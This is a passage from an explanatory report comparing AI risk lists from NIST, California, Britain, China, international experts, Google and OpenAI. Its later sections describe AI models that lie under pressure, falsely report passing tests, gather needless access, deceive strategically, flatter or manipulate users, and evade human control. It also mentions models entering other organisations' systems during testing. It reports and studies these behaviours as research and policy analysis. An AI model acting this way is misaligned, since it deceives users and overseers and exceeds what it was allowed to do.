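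Six of the risks also appear on company or industry lists: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, violent or hateful content, abusive sexual imagery, privacy and intellectual property. The other six, which are less common on those lists, are confident falsehoods, environmental damage, bias, unhealthy reliance on or attachment to AI systems, the spread of false information, and components from unvetted suppliers.

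NIST consulted an open working group and took public comments. It limited its list to risks that already had evidence behind them and left out speculative risks from more advanced systems, so loss of control has no entry. But it applied this rule unevenly. NIST included weapons even though the research it cites on biological weapons had found that language models gave attackers minimal help beyond a search engine, and even though it describes the danger as one that may arise in the future. It probably made this exception because the harm would be so severe, and the same reasoning could have justified listing loss of control.

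The profile also notes that a harm has to be worse than some alternative, a point most lists omit. Suppose a clinic introduces a chatbot that answers 95% of questions correctly in English and 70% in Navajo. Navajo speakers who had no such service before may be better off, but the gap between them and English speakers has grown. NIST acknowledges that people disagree about when such a gap counts as a harm, so it prefers examples in which the AI system leaves someone worse off than they would have been without it.

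### The instruction to remove three subjects

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. In July the White House told NIST, in *America's AI Action Plan*, to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The instruction, archived in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), applies to the general framework of 2023 and does not mention the 2024 profile. If NIST extended it to the profile, the most exposed of the twelve risks would be false information, bias and environmental damage.

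The plan's stated reason is free speech. It says that government policy should not interfere with free expression in AI systems, and that the systems the government buys should reflect truth "rather than social engineering agendas". FedScoop reported that a senior official called DEI the "main" target of a related rule on federal AI purchases.

This argument is serious when applied to misinformation, because someone has to decide which claims are false, and a company that wants government contracts may suppress lawful opinions to be safe. It doesn't apply to climate change, because recording how much electricity a model uses restricts nobody's speech. Whether it applies to bias depends on the case. A rule about how a chatbot discusses race affects expression, but testing whether a lending model rejects equally qualified applicants mostly does not.

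The 2023 framework's reference to DEI also concerns who takes part in decisions about AI risks. Under one provision, a team with diverse backgrounds and expertise should inform organisations' decisions about those risks. Removing that provision would not change the list of harms, but it would remove advice on who should help identify them.

The plan kept cyberattacks, weapons and security flaws in AI systems, the risks that matter most to national security. It also called for research on controlling AI systems and understanding how they work. It added a political test, asking NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship. In September 2025 CAISI reported that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek repeated inaccurate and misleading party narratives four times as often as American models did. This test measured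 a kind of misinformation, a word the government had told NIST to delete from its guidance two months earlier.

### What NIST did next

A year after the plan, in August 2026, NIST had not yet published a revised version of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). The web edition carried a notice that repeated the White House's instruction and stated that a revision was in progress, but the text below it was still that of 2023, including passages on inequitable outcomes and on risks to the planet. In June 2026, the project's main page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, still listed the 2024 profile. NIST also used the page to announce new work on AI in critical infrastructure.

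NIST held three workshops and published two drafts for comment while writing the original framework. It could do the same for the revision, but the White House decided part of the result when it ordered the revision, so the public could comment more easily on the wording than on whether the framework should include misinformation.

A voluntary list can still have legal consequences. A Texas law on AI, in force since January 2026, gives companies a defence if they substantially comply with the most recent version of the Generative AI Profile or with another recognised framework. If NIST removed bias from the profile's list of risks, a company in Texas could qualify for the defence without having checked for bias.

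### The accord of September 2026

In an executive order, the Trump administration also asked companies to show the government powerful new models before releasing them, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Officials finished a voluntary framework for evaluating such models by their deadline of 1 August 2026. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

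Publishing test questions about nerve agents could help an attacker, and developers could train their models to pass the tests. These are reasons to keep some test questions secret, but they don't apply to the names of the risks. OpenAI and Anthropic publish the risks they track without publishing every test.

On 29 September President Trump hosted technology executives at the White House and published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. It explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, although researchers normally reserve the term for systems far more capable than people. An executive order issued the same day told federal agencies to use the new term. Within six weeks, NIST (2026) used it in a draft taxonomy of attacks on "SI systems".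 The agency had by then spent more than a year revising its risk framework.

The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) also lists protections against unintended access to systems, and reports that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. The vice president defended the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms more critically: "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

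Most of these terms are about procedure. An auditor can check that a company follows its own controls, but someone must first decide which dangers the controls should cover. If one company's controls cover only hacking and weapons, and another's also cover fraud, both could pass their audits, but the results would not be comparable.

Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due in January 2027. If the standards name particular dangers, their drafters will have written a national list of AI risks. Otherwise, each company will keep its own list.

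### California's 50 deaths

U.S. states can write binding definitions. The 2025 plan directed federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI funding, but also said Washington should not interfere with prudent state laws. That September, California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026.

The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

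- give expert-level help in making or releasing a CBRN weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

Suppose an attacker uses expert-level help from a model to make a nerve agent and releases it in a railway station, killing 200 people, seriously injuring another 300 and causing $5 billion in property damage. The death toll alone is four times California's threshold. But the incident falls far below OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which requires thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses.

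The difference would probably not affect how OpenAI treats that model, since a model that can help kill 200 people with a chemical weapon may well be able to help kill thousands. It matters more for dangers that are unlikely to reach that scale. An agent acting without human oversight that shut down a region's ambulance dispatch might cause 80 deaths, but not thousands. California would count that as a catastrophe, but a company using OpenAI's definition could leave it off its list of dangers.

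The 200 deaths must come from a single incident and from one of the three kinds of conduct. If a chatbot told 200 people in different cities the same wrong drug dose and they all died, the Act would probably not treat the deaths as a catastrophe. The Act also excludes risks from information publicly available elsewhere in a similar form.

In its findings, the legislature expressed concern about malicious use and malfunctions, including hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, but did not explain why it set the threshold at 50 deaths. An earlier bill, SB 1047, referred to "mass casualties" without giving a number and set the main financial threshold at $500 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because it singled out the largest models whether or not they were used in risky settings.

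SB 53 also covers only very large models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, but it requires less of their developers. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and developers of any size must report serious incidents to the state. The law doesn't forbid them to release a dangerous model. Newsom signed the bill after an expert group he had appointed recommended more transparency.

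### Britain replaces "safety" with "security"

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models. Its founding paper listed four areas of work: abilities with both helpful and harmful uses, harm to society, the security of AI systems, and loss of control. Under harm to society it included biased outputs, systemic discrimination, manipulation and damage to democracy.

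On 14 February 2025 the Labour government, which had replaced Rishi Sunak's, renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, to study criminal misuse of AI.

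The government argued that this focus would give ministers better evidence about the most serious dangers, and that public confidence in the security of AI would help the economy grow. Kyle also said that the institute's work would not change. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, agreed, saying it had focused on security from the start. If they were right, the announcement mostly confirmed existing priorities, but the government was also telling researchers not to expect bias to become one.

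Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, objected that the government had explicitly cut bias out of the AI Security Institute's scope. The best defence of this decision is that Britain already has discrimination law and an equality regulator, while few public bodies can test whether a model helps someone build a weapon. That defence is incomplete, because the AI Security Institute can examine some models before their release, while an equality regulator will often see a biased model only after someone has used it to make decisions.

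The timing of the renaming led some people to suspect that Britain wanted to please the Trump administration. Three days earlier, Britain and the United States had both declined to sign a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI at a summit in Paris. Britain said the text lacked practical clarity about global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The renaming also emphasised security, so the government may simply have been consistent. In June 2025 the United States renamed its own AI Safety Institute as CAISI, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that others had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

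Loss of control is still on the British institute's list of risks, though the new name might suggest otherwise. The institute continues to study whether models could escape human oversight and funds research on preventing it. The sentence on bias is therefore a better guide to the institute's list than the change of name.

### Political content and loss of control in China

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so Chinese officials did not have to choose between the two. China's interim rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require companies to uphold "core socialist values". The rules' stated aims are to promote the technology's healthy development, safeguard national security and the public interest, and protect the rights of citizens and organisations. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register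 with the authorities.

A national standards committee set out what to test in *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, published in February 2024. It names 31 risks in five groups:

- eight kinds of content that violate core socialist values, including incitement to overthrow the state, separatism, terrorism, pornography and false information
- nine kinds of discrimination, for instance by ethnicity, sex, age, region or occupation
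- five commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property
- seven violations of other people's rights, including privacy and reputation
- two kinds of inaccurate or unreliable content, for services such as medical advice

A provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with at least 50 for each risk in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the others. The provider tests the model on at least 1,000 of these questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. A second bank of at least 500 questions covers requests the model should refuse. The provider tests the model on at least 300 of them, and it must refuse at least 95%.

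These pooled scores have the same weakness as AILuminate's overall grade. Suppose a provider's bank of 2,000 questions has the minimum 50 on subversion, and its bank of 500 has the minimum 20. A proportionate sample would include 25 of the 50 and 12 of the 20. A model that failed all of these questions and no others would score 97.5% on the first test and 96% on the second, passing both. Regulators also run their own tests, so such a model would be unlikely to reach the public.

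China's requirements are stricter than AILuminate in one respect, because a model can fail by refusing too many questions. A third bank contains questions a model should answer, including some about China's political system, history and ethnic groups, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of those sampled. This discourages providers from blocking every sensitive subject, though the answers must still be acceptable to the authorities.

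The document advises providers to watch for long-term dangers, such as models that deceive people or copy themselves, and for the use of models to write malware or make biological and chemical weapons. Its list of 31 tested risks does not include weapons or loss of control. A national standard with much the same list replaced the document in November 2025.

The committee discussed future dangers at greater length in its *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which is guidance rather than a licensing test. The first version, from September 2024, separates risks inherent in the technology, such as biased training data and poorly understood models, from risks in its use. The second group includes cyberattacks, help with weapons, "cognitive warfare" (using AI to spread propaganda and interfere in other countries) and threats to ideological security. It also includes the possibility that AI will acquire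 resources, copy itself and try to take control from people. The committee linked the framework to the Global AI Governance Initiative, a 2023 Chinese proposal that calls for AI to serve people and remain under human control.

Version 2.0 of China's framework, from September 2025, added a third group of risks for wider effects on society, including jobs, demand for resources, education and emotional dependence on human-like chatbots. It also made preventing loss of control a guiding principle and proposed grading risks by a system's use, abilities and scale. China lengthened its list in the same year that Britain and the United States narrowed theirs. But China's binding tests are still mostly about content, so a Chinese provider has a much clearer duty to prevent subversive answers than to prevent loss of control.

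China is open about the political purpose of its categories, and a Chinese provider cannot lawfully launch a chatbot to the public if it fails the political assessment. The US government also tests Chinese models for political content and sets conditions on the AI it buys, but it does not require chatbots to pass a political test before the public may use them.

### A list by independent experts

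Governments also asked scientists for an assessment that no single state would control. More than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote the second *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026. An advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations commented on drafts, but the writers decided the report's content. China nominated a panel member for this edition, but the United States did not.

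The report divides risks into three groups. Malicious use covers crime with AI-generated content, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions cover unreliable systems and loss of control. Systemic risks cover effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own choices. The European Union's Code uses "systemic" differently, applying it to weapons and hacking too.

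| Harm | NIST profile, 2024 | California, 2025 | British institute since 2025 | China's service requirements, 2024 | International report, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Advice only | Yes |
| Loss of control | No | Yes | Yes | Advice only | Yes |
| Discrimination | Yes | No | No | Yes | No separate section |
| Environmental damage | Yes | No | No | No | No separate section |
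| Incitement against the state | No | No | No | Yes | No |

Although the experts were independent, their list of risks was no broader than the governments' own. The first edition, in January 2025, had separate sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. The second left these out to concentrate on emerging risks at the frontier of AI. The experts had a scientific reason for that choice, since policymakers have the least evidence about new abilities. But the effect was similar to Britain's decision to set bias aside, and someone who read only the second edition could easily conclude that bias had become less important.

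The experts can be more candid about uncertainty than a regulator can. California's Act has to set a threshold for deaths and China's requirements have to set a pass mark, but the experts can describe researchers' disagreement about whether loss of control is likely without resolving it. Their report makes no policy recommendations and places no duties on developers, so a company can ignore the risks in it unless a government adopts them in its own rules.

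## Why deception, power-seeking and manipulation were left out, and where they now appear

The first Llama Guard filter and the MLCommons benchmark have no category for a model that lies about its work, acquires access it doesn't need, or exploits a user's loneliness. Both evaluate one answer at a time, which rarely reveals this behavior. Researchers have since found ways to test for it, and in 2025 and 2026 Google DeepMind and OpenAI added parts of it to their own lists.

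### Conduct that passes a content test

A model deceives people when it leads them to believe something that its own information indicates is false. If a coding agent tells its user "All 40 tests passed" when its log records three failures, an annotator who reads only that sentence finds no hate, crime or dangerous advice and marks it safe. The annotator can't identify the lie without the log, because the same sentence would be honest if all 40 tests had passed. False statements also aren't always deceptive. A novelist who asks for a liar's speech isn't deceived by it, and a model that repeats an error from its training data is mistaken rather than dishonest.

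Power-seeking means gaining or keeping resources, access or influence beyond what a task needs. An agent asked to book a meeting room might request access to the office calendar, then the staff directory, then the payroll system, and keep all three after making the booking. The wording of each request is polite and ordinary, so a reviewer would have to read the whole sequence and know what booking a room requires to see the problem.

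Manipulation changes someone's beliefs or behaviour by bypassing or exploiting their judgement. A companion chatbot might tell a lonely user every evening that nobody else understands them. This breaks none of the 12 MLCommons rules. One user might laugh at it, while another gradually stops calling friends. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, call manipulation "dyadic", meaning it takes place between two parties. They argue that benchmarks can't measure it fully, because it succeeds only if a person changes their mind.

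Testers can avoid some of these problems by giving annotators more to look at, such as the agent's log or a month of conversations. But this is slower and more expensive than grading single answers, and it needs a different kind of definition.

### Separating lies from mistakes

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. Each of its roughly 1,500 examples is built around a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. One prompt gives the model a reason to lie. Others ask about the same fact neutrally three times, and for yes-or-no facts two indirect questions check that the answers are consistent. Consistent neutral answers count as the model's "belief", whether or not a model believes things as people do. The model lies if its statement under pressure contradicts that belief.

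honesty score = 1 − (number of lies / number of examples)

None of the 30 models was openly honest in more than 46% of cases. Grok 2 lied in 63% of cases, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. The score favors evasive models because evasion doesn't count as a lie, so a model that evaded every question would score 100%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet must have evaded, refused or shown no settled belief in at least 27% of cases.

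Ren and colleagues also found that, across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). A company that tests only for factual accuracy could therefore report steady progress while its models lied no less often.

The figures combine two faults in a single percentage. In some examples the model lies to its user, while in others it writes something false that the user could pass on to the public, which is closer to ordinary misuse. The benchmark also does not measure lies of omission, and its automated grading matched the researchers' own labels 86.4% of the time on a sample of 150. All the models date from early 2025 or before, so the results show that the behaviour existed and that researchers could count it, but they are weak evidence of how often current models lie.

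### A test for scheming

A model schemes if it covertly and strategically pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Google tested Gemini 3 Pro for the abilities this requires before releasing it, and published the results in the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Google reasoned that a model could do severe harm by sabotaging code, research or decisions only if it had a basic understanding of its own situation and could hide its actions as well as the most skilled people. Gemini 3 Pro solved three of 11 challenges on situational awareness and one of four on stealth. In one of the challenges, the model works as a customer support agent that could resolve more tickets by breaking the rules, while a separate system makes occasional checks.

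Outside testers examined the model's inclinations as well as its abilities and found "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google's experts accepted that this might affect users in rare cases, but judged severe harm very unlikely because the model was not good enough at stealth or at understanding its situation.

That reasoning holds while models deceive clumsily enough for people to catch them, but later models may be harder to catch. It also leaves out smaller harms. If an agent falsely reports that it has backed up someone's files, that person may lose years of work, which no capability framework would count as a catastrophe.

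There is less evidence on power-seeking. Akbulut and colleagues mention MACHIAVELLI, a 2023 benchmark that measures it alongside deception and manipulation, but only in a game setting. The incidents of summer 2026, in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic got into other organisations' systems during testing, are more realistic examples of models gaining access nobody had given them. They don't show that the models would have tried to keep that access after the task ended.

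### Flattery and attachment

The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the best-known case of such conduct. Most of its flattering answers would have passed a content test individually, because the problem was the pattern across them and its effect on users.

Emotional reliance is even harder to detect in a single answer. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users, or roughly 1.2 million people, showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. The estimate depends on the company's own definition of attachment and on software that infers it from text, and attachment does not always harm people. OpenAI still added emotional reliance to its standard tests for new models.

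### Ten thousand people and a persuasive chatbot

Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, published the largest of these tests in March 2026. They ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, using Gemini 3 Pro. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) explains the distinction behind these studies with two chatbots that discuss a medical decision. One gives the patient facts that help them choose well, and the other uses fear to push them into a choice that damages their health.

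Participants first rated their view of a national policy, an investment or a dietary supplement from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three groups. The first read information cards that favoured one side. The second talked to a chatbot with a hidden goal of persuading them and instructions not to deceive them or invent facts. The third talked to a chatbot with instructions to use manipulative tactics. Afterwards, everyone rated their view again and chose whether to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus of about $3. The charities, funds and supplements were fictitious, and the researchers told participants so at the end.

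The researchers reported the effects as odds ratios. Suppose 40 of 200 people who read the cards donate, and 60 of 200 people who talked to the chatbot do. The odds of donating are 40/160, or 0.25, in the first group and 60/140, or 0.43, in the second. The odds ratio is 0.43/0.25, or about 1.7. A ratio of 1 would mean the chatbot made no difference.

| Subject | Chatbots compared with cards | What instructions to manipulate added |
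|---|---|---|
| Public policy | More people strengthened or reversed their view and agreed to sign a petition; no clear change in donations | No significant difference |
| Finance | More people strengthened or reversed their view and staked their bonus | More strengthened views, otherwise no significant difference |
| Health | The chatbot without such instructions strengthened fewer views than the cards did | More reversed views |

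In the policy studies, software checked the two chatbots' answers for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to guilt, false urgency and pressure to conform. It found at least one in 30.3% of answers from the chatbot instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% of the other's, but the first chatbot was no more effective. Appeals to fear or guilt may have backfired, as people who met them were less likely to move towards the chatbot's position. People who heard it malign a group were more likely to do so. These last results are tentative because the researchers made many comparisons without correcting for chance findings.

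The studies counted every change of mind, regardless of cause, so the comparison with cards mostly measures persuasion. The difference between the two chatbots is better evidence of what manipulation adds, and on public policy, manipulation had no detectable additional effect. This makes it harder to justify adding a rule against manipulative phrases to a content taxonomy, because a model could fail for appeals to guilt that only annoy people, while another could pass despite changing their minds by subtler means.

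Results from one country were also a poor guide to results in another. Of 24 comparisons between India and the two Western countries, 22 showed a significant difference. Each participant had only one, low-stakes conversation, and the researchers did not study companionship, romance or mental health, so they would probably have missed the attachment that OpenAI found among its users.

### Four reasons for leaving them out

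The most common reason list-writers have given for omitting these behaviours is that nobody agrees on how to measure them. MLCommons called them hard to measure, and OpenAI made measurability a condition for tracking a danger. Many measures now exist, but they give conflicting results. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research group FAR.AI, counts how often a model tries to persuade people of harmful views, whether or not it succeeds. Google's studies also count success. Before the release of Gemini 3 Pro, Google found that the model used manipulative tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro but changed people's beliefs and behaviour about as much.

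A company could deal with this by publishing both results. Cost is a better objection, because Google recruited 610 people for its study of Gemini 3 Pro, whereas software can grade thousands of answers with no participants.

MLCommons also called deception and autonomous action "more speculative" than the hazards on its list. That still fairly describes a catastrophe caused by a deceptive model, but not the deception itself, since models were already lying under pressure when Ren and colleagues tested them in early 2025. A list can include an existing behaviour without predicting that it will lead to disaster, as MLCommons did with defamation.

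OpenAI argues that companies can best deal with manipulation after release, and its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet regulators' requirements, says this of influence operations in particular. This is a good point. If a propagandist used 500 accounts to write 10,000 individually unremarkable posts, no test before release could detect the campaign, and only a company that could see the accounts together would notice it.

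The argument doesn't apply to a model's own tendencies. A model that deceives its developers can do damage inside the company before release, because staff use it before the public does. A user's attachment to a model grows in private conversations, so there is no campaign to detect. OpenAI quickly withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o, but the public had already been using it. Companies can also combine testing with monitoring. Google tests for manipulation before release and monitors its models afterwards.

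The objection about political speech is the hardest to answer. A company that treats persuasion as a hazard may end up deciding which political arguments its users can hear or write, and it will be tempted to call arguments manipulative when it dislikes their conclusions. Akbulut and colleagues avoid part of this problem by defining manipulation by method. False urgency is the same tactic whether the appeal is to raise taxes or cut them, and a model that changes someone's mind with sound evidence has not manipulated them.

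Other tactics on their list are harder to separate from ordinary politics. A campaigner who warns of floods and one who warns of crime both appeal to fear, and each side will think the other is exaggerating. A tester could reduce the bias by having the model argue both sides of each question and checking that the grader treats them alike. Definitions based on outcomes carry more risk. OpenAI's definition includes "coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion", which a government could apply to an opposition party. The objection doesn't apply to tests of whether a model deceives people about its own work or gains needless access to a payroll system, because those tests don't restrict anyone's politics.

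### What Google added in versions 3.0 and 3.1

Google was already tracking deceptive alignment when it published version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) in September 2025. That version added harmful manipulation as a risk with its own Critical Capability Level, which a model reaches if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this would reasonably result in severe harm. Flynn, King and Dragan say in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) that the addition builds on the company's research into how AI manipulates people.

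Google calls the manipulation level exploratory, but if a model reaches it, the public can't use that model until staff have written a safety case, an argument that the company has reduced the risk to an acceptable level, and a governance body has accepted it. Google recommended only moderate protection against theft of such a model, reasoning that manipulation does its damage slowly and that societies can defend themselves. Axios asked what the company was doing to limit the danger, and a representative replied that it was tracking the ability and had developed new tests (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

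Version 3.0 treated misalignment more loosely. It described two levels at which a model might undermine human control. The higher level covered models that could do so even while people monitored their reasoning. Google called both levels illustrative and attached no rule about when the risk would be acceptable. As a result, no rule linked the outside testers' finding about strategic deception in Gemini 3 Pro to a decision about its release.

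Google changed this on 17 April 2026, in version 3.1. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* reports that this was the only version released without a press release, though Google added a note to its announcement of the previous one. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) moves the lower of the two misalignment levels, almost word for word, into a new class called Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. If a model reaches this level, Google must periodically assess the risk, including from sensitive uses inside the company, and add safeguards if it finds the risk unacceptable. It may also accept the risk if it judges the model very unlikely to have dangerous inclinations. The framework drops the higher level, and its thresholds for automated AI research now cover the more severe dangers of misalignment.

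Version 3.1 still treats manipulation as exploratory, although Google now recommends somewhat stronger protection against theft. It also still classes manipulation as misuse, which requires a person to misuse the model. Nobody misused GPT-4o when it flattered people, and its flattery did not undermine human control. The case that first drew public attention to this kind of harm would therefore fit neither category well.

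### OpenAI's framework for regulators

OpenAI wrote a second framework, alongside its Preparedness Framework, to satisfy California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. It uses California's figures for deaths and damage as examples of severe harm. It also covers the Code's four risks, including manipulation, which puts manipulation back on an OpenAI list after the company dropped persuasion in 2025.

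OpenAI describes three tiers of increasing ability for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also has three tiers for loss of control. At the first, a model can complete complicated tasks but falls short of experts and deceives people only in narrow tests that prompt it to. At the second, it works at about the level of an expert and can reliably escape detection. At the third, it outperforms the best experts, and monitoring can no longer rule out that it is evading human control. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern AI that improves itself.

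The loss-of-control tiers combine two abilities that may not develop together. A model that outperforms every expert but is bad at hiding its actions would meet half of the third tier's description and half of the first's. OpenAI does not explain where it would place such a model.

Manipulation has no tiers. OpenAI writes that it estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks, but is in the early stages of working out how to assess manipulation.

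| Framework | Manipulation | Deception and loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Google 3.0, September 2025 | One exploratory level, with a safety case before release | Two illustrative levels, no rule on acceptable risk |
| Google 3.1, April 2026 | The same level, with stronger security | One tracked level, with risk assessments and a rule on acceptable risk |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Named, no tiers | Three tiers, exploratory except for self-improvement |

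This fits poorly with the Code of Practice, which asks companies to set measurable levels for each of the four risks. OpenAI describes its document as a public summary, so it may have given the EU's AI Office more detail. If it hasn't, the AI Office could reasonably ask why OpenAI didn't define a level and test a model against it, as Google did.

### Whether a category without a threshold changes any decision

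OpenAI says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, and it decides this by reviewing the tiers for each category of risk. Manipulation has no tiers to review. Staff can still raise concerns, but OpenAI released GPT-4o even though some testers thought it seemed slightly off. A threshold has more influence, as OpenAI showed when it paused some work on Astra because of the Critical level for cyberattacks.

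For Gemini 3 Pro, the new categories did not change Google's decision either. The model fell short of the manipulation level, and the misalignment levels could not have stopped it. In its account of the manipulation study, Google says the results were not near the alert threshold but doesn't give the threshold as a number, so readers have to trust that it was set sensibly.

A category can be useful even before it has a threshold, because someone is then given the job of testing for it. Google's misalignment levels were illustrative in September 2025, and seven months later one of them had a rule attached. Google's work on manipulation also grew, from one study of 610 people to nine studies in three countries. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, has about 15 pages on manipulation, including a section on testing by outsiders. But the report's chapter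 on safeguards against misuse has sections on cyberattacks and weapons and none on manipulation.

The categories also help regulators question companies. If a company has named manipulation as a systemic risk, the AI Office can ask what the company has done about it, and the company can hardly answer that the subject is irrelevant to its models.

That is much weaker than a rule that can stop a release, and companies could write such a rule without waiting for a perfect measure. Google could commit to a full review of any model that doubles its predecessor's odds of reversing people's views in the same experiment. The threshold would be somewhat arbitrary, like California's threshold of 50 deaths, but outsiders could check whether Google had kept its commitment.

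## Whose values and whose harms the lists reflect

Researchers can now compare dozens of hazard lists to see which harms most of them include and which almost none do. Other projects have invited local experts or volunteers to write test prompts or a whole taxonomy. Both kinds of work suggest that what a list includes depends heavily on who wrote it.

### What companies and governments named

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* compares 24 documents line by line. Eight are government policies from the European Union, the United States and China. The other 16 are usage rules from nine AI developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Baidu. The researchers worked by hand because a language model might have invented risks. They extracted every risk a document explicitly mentioned, merged those that differed only in wording and sorted the results into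 groups. For example, OpenAI restricted tailored legal, medical and financial advice, while Google's rules for its Gemma models also covered accounting. The researchers counted the first three subjects as shared and accounting as unique to Google.

"AI Risk Categorization Decoded" lists 314 detailed categories in 45 groups, but the total depends partly on the counting method. For discrimination, the paper combines 20 protected characteristics, such as race and caste, with each of three kinds of discriminatory activity, which gives 60 categories. The same method gives 72 categories for privacy. A company could cover most of these 132 categories in two sentences, yet they make up 42% of the total.

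The companies agreed on much less. Of the 45 groups, only four appear in all 13 sets of company rules: harassment, other criminal activity, privacy violations, and types of sensitive data. Even within a shared group, the rules can differ. Harassment has 11 detailed categories, such as threats and publishing someone's address, and no company's rules cover more than six.

The lists have some surprising omissions. Only Stability AI, which makes image generators, named non-consensual nudity as a specific risk, and only OpenAI's 2024 rules covered discouraging people from voting. No company mentioned undermining workers' rights or monitoring staff excessively, although President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI did. Company rules restrict what customers may do with a model, so they could easily have forbidden employers from using one to monitor staff excessively. President Trump has since revoked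 the executive order, which was the only one of the 24 documents to name these harms.

Government documents were usually more general than company rules and often left out specific harms that those rules name, such as a model encouraging self-harm. The EU's data protection law and AI Act together mention 23 of the 45 groups, but the AI Act attaches mandatory requirements to only seven.

The comparison excludes capability frameworks, so it doesn't show how often companies consider loss of control. It also doesn't show that longer lists are better. DeepSeek's rules covered the most groups, but some of its categories, such as "subverting state power", come from Chinese regulations, and the researchers regard enforcing them as censorship.

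### Counting 1,725 risks

The MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database, compares lists on a larger scale. By the latest count, it holds 1,725 risks from 74 taxonomies and frameworks (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, *The AI risk repository*, 2026). The project's first paper, *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), explains the method. The researchers searched academic databases, asked the people who wrote the lists they found to suggest others, and followed up references. They copied each risk as its source presented it, with a page number, and sorted the risks by cause and by subject, with 24 subdomains in the subject scheme.

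The April 2025 version had 1,612 risks from 65 documents. The average document covered eight of the 24 subdomains, and the broadest, *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, covered 19.

| Subject | Share of documents that mention it | Share of all risks |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | 63% | 6% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 57% | 5% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 48% | 7% |
| Concentration of power | 41% | 4% |
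| Environmental harm | 38% | 4% |
| False or misleading information | 37% | 3% |
| Toxic content | 33% | 8% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 25% | 4% |
| Competitive pressure on developers | 21% | 1% |
| AI welfare | 3% | Under 1% |

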